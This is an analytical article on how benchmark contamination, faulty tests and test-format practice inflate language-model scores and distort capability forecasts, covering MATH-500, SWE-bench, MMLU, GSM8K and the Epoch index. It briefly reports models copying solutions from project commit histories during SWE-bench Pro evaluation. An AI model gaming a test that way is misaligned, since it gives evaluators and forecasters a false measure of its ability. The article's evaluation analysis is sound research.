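In 2025, several research teams reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). They gave each model the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly.

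| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the model. Llama's figures were 2.4% and 1.0%. Qwen's much lower score on the newer problems is strong evidence of memorization, because a general ability to guess the end of a problem should have helped there too. The two Qwen models have the same number of parameters, so the difference between them probably comes from their training data.

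These results do not show how many points contamination added to Qwen's MATH-500 score. The model may have been able to solve many of the memorized problems anyway, and Wu and colleagues did not write a matched set of new competition problems.

One study tested whether the gains from random rewards survive on clean data. The researchers wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, such as sums of fractions and powers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with different rewards. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, although they had clearly raised accuracy on MATH-500. Rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

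Part of that rise came from the prompt format rather than from memorization or reasoning. The Qwen base models did much worse when the tester wrapped the question in the official chat format. According to Wu and colleagues, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain came from adapting to this format, which brought its score back to what it could already reach without the format.

Wu and colleagues' experiment does not rule out the rival explanation that Qwen benefits from random rewards because it is good at mathematics, although they say it does. Random rewards might strengthen habits that help with finding a method for a competition problem but not with the careful calculation needed to evaluate a long expression. Training and testing on new competition problems would have been a better check. The results still undermine the claim that random rewards teach mathematical reasoning, since the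 evidence for it came mainly from a benchmark that Qwen had partly memorized.

For forecasting, the main danger is a false estimate of algorithmic progress. A forecaster who credited the MATH-500 gains to a new training method would have expected similar gains on other problems and in other model families. Wu and colleagues tested only models of 7 billion and 8 billion parameters and fitted no trend, so their results don't show how Qwen's inflation changes with size.

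### Memorized fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI, which created this version in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because it found that models had memorized some of the fixes and that some of the tests rejected correct solutions (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

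To look for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such hints. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score.

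In a separate audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentions, and others checked for features it left out.

Faulty tests distort a trend even if no model has memorized anything. Let b be the share of tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, g the model's score on the sound tasks, and r the probability that it passes a faulty task anyway. Then

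observed score = (1 − b) · g + b · r.

The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so b is at least 16.4%. If models could not pass any of them, no score could exceed 83.6%, and a real gain of 10 points would appear as 8.4. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. Much of this slow progress could reflect the benchmark's ceiling, and a forecaster who fitted a curve to the scores might wrongly conclude that coding ability was levelling off.

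Memorization has the opposite effect because it raises r. A model that remembers the original fix also remembers the function name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month gain. On one of them, the model mentioned in its reasoning that a required parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. The model could have learned this from ordinary release notes, so it doesn't prove that the model had seen the benchmark, but the knowledge gave it the same advantage either way.

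OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the benchmark as resistant to contamination and reports that the leading models scored considerably lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks are also harder by design, so the difference does not measure score inflation. OpenAI found less memorization in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

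Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tests and descriptions rather than memorization, so the withdrawal should not count as a second case of contamination.

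Faults in SWE-bench Pro can lower scores, when strict tests reject correct solutions, or raise them, when weak tests accept incomplete ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models had scored as high as 80.3%. By the agents' count, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks, and weak tests could account for only 4.1 of those points. The rest must come from tasks with strict tests or poor descriptions, which a model might pass by guessing well, remembering the answer, or having access to it during the test.

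The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Such copying inflates a score even when the training data is uncontaminated, so searching that data would not reveal it.

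The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 1 point a month, while the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. An S-curve explains some of this difference, because SWE-bench Verified was near its ceiling and SWE-bench Pro was in the steep middle. OpenAI uses such scores to track and forecast dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The audits cast doubt on both rates, but neither announcement includes a trend refitted without the faulty or memorized tasks.

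### Leaks from private tests

Secrecy protects a new test only for a while. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to developers' servers to retest commercial models. They thought it unlikely that developers would train on such data, but held a few problems in reserve in case the set leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. Parts of the new TruthfulQA questions went online on 1 January 2024, and Haimes and colleagues guarantee their accuracy only for models whose training data ends before that date.

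A leaked retest can itself produce a false trend. Later models may have trained on both the old and the new questions, which shrinks the gap between their scores on the two sets. A forecaster could mistake the smaller gap for evidence that developers had cleaned up their data.

Developers can also overfit to a private test without seeing its questions if they can submit many versions of a model and see the scores. The effect is largest on small tests. In the example of 20 equally good versions, the best score would be about 12 points too high by luck alone on a 30-problem competition, compared with about 2 points on a test the size of GSM8K. Balunovic and colleagues limit this risk by evaluating each model once per competition, with the settings its developer recommends. They also object that private benchmarks are hard for others to verify and that the benchmarks' owners may give only some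 developers access.

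## Comparing model families and release dates at equal compute

Forecasting a trend over a wide range of compute usually requires pooling models from many developers. At equal compute, one of these models can outscore another because its training data was better, included examples in the test's format or contained the test questions. Retraining all the models on the same data would separate these causes, but it would cost far too much. Researchers studying finished models have to rely on statistics, changes to the test or a little additional training.

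### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K with the same settings. They used only models with a known number of training tokens so they could calculate pretraining compute. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention training on the test task around then. For example, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by testing how they affected benchmark scores.

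In the regression, scores stay at chance (25% on MMLU) until the logarithm of compute reaches c, the point of emergence, and then rise by α per unit of log compute. θ is how much higher the newer models score on average at equal compute.

Suppose α is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, c corresponds to 10²² operations and θ is 7 points. At 10²³ operations, the regression predicts 40% for an older model and 47% for a newer one. The older model would need about three times as much compute to reach 47%, which a forecaster could easily read as a threefold improvement in algorithms.

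At equal compute, newer models led older ones by a statistically significant 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same practice data, with three passes through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, often starting from chance-level scores. Afterwards, the difference was about half a point on each benchmark and not statistically significant.

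Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results with release-date cutoffs in September 2023 and January 2024, and with 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. They also split the base models by training language. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, and this gap also disappeared after fine-tuning. The two splits overlap considerably, so the language split is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that release date is a proxy for a difference in training data.

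Equal scores at equal compute don't show that test practice was the only thing that changed. Newer models tend to be more overtrained, which uses training compute less efficiently. Llama 3 8B, for example, performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute. If overtraining lowered the newer models' scores, better data or algorithms may have offset the loss, and the regression would show no difference.

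### Recreating the lead in older models

Fine-tuning might have made the two groups equal for some reason unrelated to earlier practice. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the lead deliberately. They took older models with at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, fine-tuned a copy of each for one pass through the practice data, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After the researchers fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

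In another check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and score. The classifier was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. Once the older models had trained on 64,000 practice examples, it was right about 52% of the time, close to chance.

These experiments show that test-task training can produce a lead as large as the newer models' lead. That doesn't establish it as the cause, because leaked test questions might have produced the same pattern of scores.

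### Answer format and memorized answers

The best evidence against leaks comes from changing the answer format. MMLU is normally a multiple-choice test in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model sees only the question, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. For the baker question, a cloze test would compare the probabilities of "18", "30" and the other options as continuations. A multiple-choice test would print "A. 18", "B. 30" and so on, and the model would have to answer "A".

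Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested all three benchmarks in both formats. The table shows the absolute difference between newer and older models at equal compute. Every difference above 6 points is a significant lead for the newer models, and no difference below 2 points is significant.

| Benchmark | Cloze (points) | Multiple choice (points) | Multiple choice after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
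| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models led only when they had to choose a letter. If they had memorized the text of more answers, they should have led in the cloze format too. The researchers conclude that newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions but don't necessarily know more, and that training on the test task probably affects these scores more than contamination does.

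This argument is weaker if a model has memorized answer letters. A copy of MMLU on the web may list the options and give the answer as "B". A model that had memorized the letter would gain in the multiple-choice format but perhaps not in the cloze format. The Hubble experiments showed that such effects are possible. WinoGrande items planted in the training data in one format did not help, and even hurt, when the test used another.

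The format experiment also leaves out GSM8K, where the lead was largest and the answers are numbers. The GSM1k retest is more useful here. No model in it lost more than 8 points on new problems, so memory of particular problems is unlikely to explain most of the 19-point average lead.

The maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, considered GPQA and MuSR free of contamination. Access to the test set of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was restricted, and MuSR was still recent when the models came out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that newer models still led on both benchmarks, but that practice on other multiple-choice questions reduced the difference to at most 0.2 points. This is good evidence for test-task training, because leaks were unlikely.

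The adjustment worked less well on two other benchmarks, removing only 19% of the lead on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 33% on the most difficult level of MATH. Both remaining leads were significant. The researchers suspect that the practice data was a poor match, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and most practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. For MATH, they point to its heavier use of formula notation. Leaked MATH problems could also produce such a lead, and the adjustment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

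### Whether the adjustment removes memorized answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues claim that their adjustment makes comparisons fair whether a model's lead came from practice or from memorization. Their experiments support this only for practice. They gave some models additional practice and showed that giving it to all of them removed the difference, but they never planted test questions in the training data and checked whether fine-tuning removed the resulting advantage.

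Fine-tuning on the practice data probably would not remove all of the gain from leaked questions, and a model that remembers answers should keep many of them. Three passes through the data come to roughly 90 million tokens for multiple choice and 600 million for mathematics, whereas OLMo-7B needed more than 80 billion tokens of further training to lose 87% of its gain from leaked questions.

Fine-tuning makes memorized answers less valuable, because the model can solve more of the questions without them. Suppose the whole benchmark leaked to the newer models and they recall 10% of the answers they would otherwise miss. Memory adds 6 points if their clean score is 40%, but only 4 if fine-tuning raises the clean score to 60% and the recall rate stays the same.

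In a causal analysis of the adjusted scores, the newer models' remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9, 95% confidence interval about −2 to 1) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2, interval about −6 to 6). A remaining lead of 4 points would therefore have been detectable on MMLU but not on GSM8K. The newer models probably did not gain many more MMLU points from memorization than the older ones did, but the GSM8K data are too imprecise to support a similar conclusion.

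The analysis also assumes that the benefit of task-specific training levels off. Otherwise, a model that had already received such training would stay ahead after every model received the same additional amount. The lead on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared after fine-tuning, which supports this assumption, although fine-tuning could also have hidden a small advantage from some other source.

Contamination that older and newer models share does not appear in θ. Almost all of the 56 models came out after MMLU and GSM8K, so both groups could have seen the questions. If larger models in both groups recalled more of them, the extra inflation would appear in α, the slope that a forecaster extends. The adjustment could therefore remove differences in practice between the groups and still leave a slope that is too steep. Applying it to the matched contaminated and clean Hubble models would show how much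 of a leak's effect remains after the adjustment.

### Rankings and measured progress

Test practice changes how model families appear to rank. Without adjustment, the Pythia models score no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, Llama 2 does better, and Qwen 1.5 beats both at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all three families followed very similar trends after the same fine-tuning. A forecaster looking only at the original Pythia scores might have concluded that scaling up Pythia was useless.

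Across all 56 models, the adjustment changed a model's rank by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where the largest change was 21 places, and by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU. Xiao and Cheng found that rankings barely changed when they replaced benchmark questions with paraphrases. These results are compatible because paraphrasing a question makes remembering it less useful but doesn't reduce the benefit of having practised the format.

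The adjustment has an even larger effect on estimates of progress. Progress here is measured as the area between two curves drawn through the best scores at each level of compute, one for the older models and one for all models. Fine-tuning reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. A few hours or days of fine-tuning could therefore give an older model most of the apparent gain in performance per unit of compute since November 2023.

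Whether a forecaster should use the adjusted or unadjusted scores depends on what they are forecasting. Developers will probably continue to train on test-like data, so the unadjusted scores may be better for predicting the published score of the next base model. The adjusted scores are better for predicting how well a model could perform after users fine-tune it for their own task, and for estimating how much algorithms have improved.

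### Emergence at lower compute

Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions also changes the point at which scores rise above chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of these questions and re-estimated that point, c, each time. They also fitted a straight line to the same MMLU scores as a function of log compute.

| Practice examples | Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance | R² of a straight line |
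|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, the estimated point of emergence fell about 23-fold, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. The pattern was similar on GSM8K. The smaller models evidently had relevant knowledge that they could not express in the test's format.

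Some researchers have argued that emergence is an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise on MMLU when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The cloze format, however, gave a smoother trend without fine-tuning.

If later and larger models have had more training for the benchmark task, a jump in their scores may reflect that training as well as scale. A forecaster can correct for this by first giving all models the same task-specific fine-tuning. Small models' results then help predict those of large ones. However, the resulting trend applies to models fine-tuned for the task, and a model used without such fine-tuning may score below it. Leaked answers would also still affect the trend to the extent that the models remember them.

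### Family efficiency in observational scaling laws

A forecaster can let the statistical model account for differences between families instead of fine-tuning all the models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) builds a scaling law from about 100 public models without training new ones. The law treats benchmark performance as a function of a few underlying capabilities and assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities.

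A simplified version with one capability and a straight line shows why such a term can't identify contamination. For family j, let

observed score = s · (log C + eⱼ) + iⱼ,

where s is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, eⱼ is the family's efficiency advantage and iⱼ is its inflation. The scores reveal only the sum s · eⱼ + iⱼ. Suppose s is 10 and a family scores 8 points above the others at every level of compute. It may have no leaked data and use compute 6.3 times as efficiently, since 10^0.8 is about 6.3, or it may have ordinary efficiency and 8 points of inflation. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and no number of additional models from the same family would decide between them.

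An efficiency term can still give the right forecast for the family's next model if the inflation stays at 8 points. A family-specific slope would also fit inflation that rises steadily with size, but it would again attribute the increase to efficiency.

Comparing families on several benchmarks provides some protection. If a family does unusually well on one benchmark and normally on the rest, a few shared capabilities can't easily explain the difference, and the excess shows up as an error in the fit. But a family whose corpus contains many of the benchmarks, or whose training includes practice in a common format, does better on all of them and looks more capable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that test-task training may be the main way developers have improved this kind of compute efficiency.

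Ruan also found that simpler benchmarks predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, meaning on tasks that require a series of actions. Such predictions can help detect contamination. Remembering answers to a school arithmetic test should not help a model operate software, so a heavily contaminated family should score below its prediction on agent tasks. The check only works if the agent tasks haven't leaked as well, and an uncontaminated family that is bad at agent tasks would also score below its prediction.

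### Upper limits fitted to thousands of models

*Prescriptive Scaling*, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates the score that a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. The data cover about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. The six benchmarks are GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro, Big Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. For each, the researchers fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores:

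q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz))).

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fitting method penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 2% of models lie above it. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the MATH problems.

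Zhang and colleagues chose a percentile instead of the maximum partly because single models can have extreme scores, for example through severe contamination. One derivative of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on Big Bench Hard and 48% on MATH, while the next best derivatives of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but a method that used the maximum would have treated these scores as attainable by any model of that size.

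The 98th percentile is less robust when contamination is more common. Suppose that 100 models with equal compute score between 30% and 50%, and that contamination raises five of them from 40% to 60%. The average rises by only 1 point, while the 98th percentile rises from just under 50% to 60%. Contaminated models are more likely than others to score near the top, which is the part of the distribution this method measures. Leaks can also spread through a shared base model. Llama 3 8B alone has 633 derivatives in the leaderboard data, which could all inherit test items from its pretraining corpus.

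The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted an S-curve in one period and tested it on the next. About 98% of the newer models should fall below the older curve. On Big Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share that did was within 2 points of that target, so at most about 4% of newer models beat the old limit. This is a modest result, because a flat line that ignored compute missed the target by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

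Stable limits are some evidence that contamination on these four benchmarks was not growing quickly. If each new generation had memorized many more answers, more models should have scored above the earlier curve. But score inflation already present in the first period would not show up in this comparison, and the later periods are only three months long.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Much of the gain in mathematics must be real, since models also improved greatly on newly set competition problems, but contamination could have contributed. The Qwen2.5 models, which can complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, were not yet available in the first period, but by the last they were the basis of about 41% of the models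 in the published counts of common base models. However, the old limit on attainable scores failed most clearly in the earliest comparison, when Qwen2.5 derivatives made up only about 4% of the newer models. Even 4% is enough to distort a limit that only 2% of models should exceed, so refitting the curve without these derivatives would be a useful test.

Results from an older version of the leaderboard, which included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, are quite different. Scores on several benchmarks jumped between the first two periods, and by the third all of them had levelled off. Additional compute then brought little or no gain, except on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the benchmarks were too old or severely contaminated. A benchmark that has become too easy produces the same flat curve as one that has leaked, so these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

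### The AIME 2025 shift test

To look for contamination of AIME 2025, which took place in February of that year, Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on it with their scores on MATH-500. The test uses the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns an S-curve into a straight line. If scores on two benchmarks are both S-curves in log compute, their logits are both linear in log compute, and so each is a linear function of the other. In slightly different letters, the regression is

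logit(y) = a + b · logit(s) + γ · Post,

where y is a model's AIME 2025 score and s is its MATH-500 score. Post is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. A positive γ means that the later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

The estimated shift was positive but not significant, so the researchers conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores, though modest effects remain possible. With a p-value of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval extends to more than twice the estimate, so the data are also compatible with a much larger shift.

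This test can miss contamination shared by both benchmarks. Suppose that leaks raise the later models' logit by u on AIME and by v on MATH-500. Then γ is roughly u − b · v. If b is 1 and leaks raise a later model's MATH-500 score from 80% to 88%, its logit rises by about 0.6. The same rise in logit on AIME takes a clean score of 40% to 55%. γ would then be zero despite 15 points of inflation on AIME. If MATH-500 had leaked more heavily than that, γ would be negative. Leaks that raised both scores equally for earlier and later models would mostly be absorbed into a.

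A positive γ would not prove contamination either. Later models often reason for longer before answering, which may help more on difficult AIME problems than on MATH-500, where many scores are already high. Release dates are also a poor measure of exposure. A model released in late February 2025 had probably finished most of its training before the competition, so counting it as exposed makes a real effect look smaller.

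The assumption behind the regression is also doubtful. In another part of the same study, frontier models did not improve with more compute on the hardest MATH problems or on a mock AIME. The two scores could still be related through general mathematical skill, but the argument from two S-curves in compute does not establish that the relationship is linear. Using new, unpublished problems instead of MATH-500 for the comparison would avoid shared leaks.

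### Contamination in Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index fits its S-curves to benchmark scores alone, without using compute or release dates. The method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, but it does not model or correct for contamination.

Epoch AI warns in its documentation that models may have seen similar or identical questions in training. It also blocks bots from its records of model answers to keep the benchmark questions in them out of training data. Blocking bots may reduce future leaks, but neither measure changes existing scores.

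The slopes of the fitted S-curves give a rough idea of the possible error. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so an increase from 50% to 60% corresponds to 1.9 index points. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, the same increase corresponds to 5.1 points. If a model were scored on ten benchmarks like ARC-AGI and one score were inflated from 50% to 60%, its index would rise by about 0.2 points. If all ten were inflated this way, it would rise by 1.9 points, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

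The effect on the trend depends on which models are contaminated. If leaks raise every model's logit on a benchmark equally, the fit estimates a lower difficulty for the benchmark and the differences between models stay the same. If newer models have seen more of many benchmarks, the index counts the gain as capability and the trend becomes too steep. If leaks on a single benchmark are uneven, its scores may look noisy, and the fit should then give them less weight. This down-weighting does not protect against leaks that affect many benchmarks in the same way, or against practice in a common answer format.

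Similar benchmarks can also count too heavily. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding any data. Two benchmarks that draw on the same leaked source could have a similar effect. The method uses each model's average score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. It therefore can't detect when a model fails easy questions but answers hard ones correctly, which might be a sign of memorization. Ho and colleagues recommend collecting results for individual questions and adapting the method to use them, which would make this check possible.
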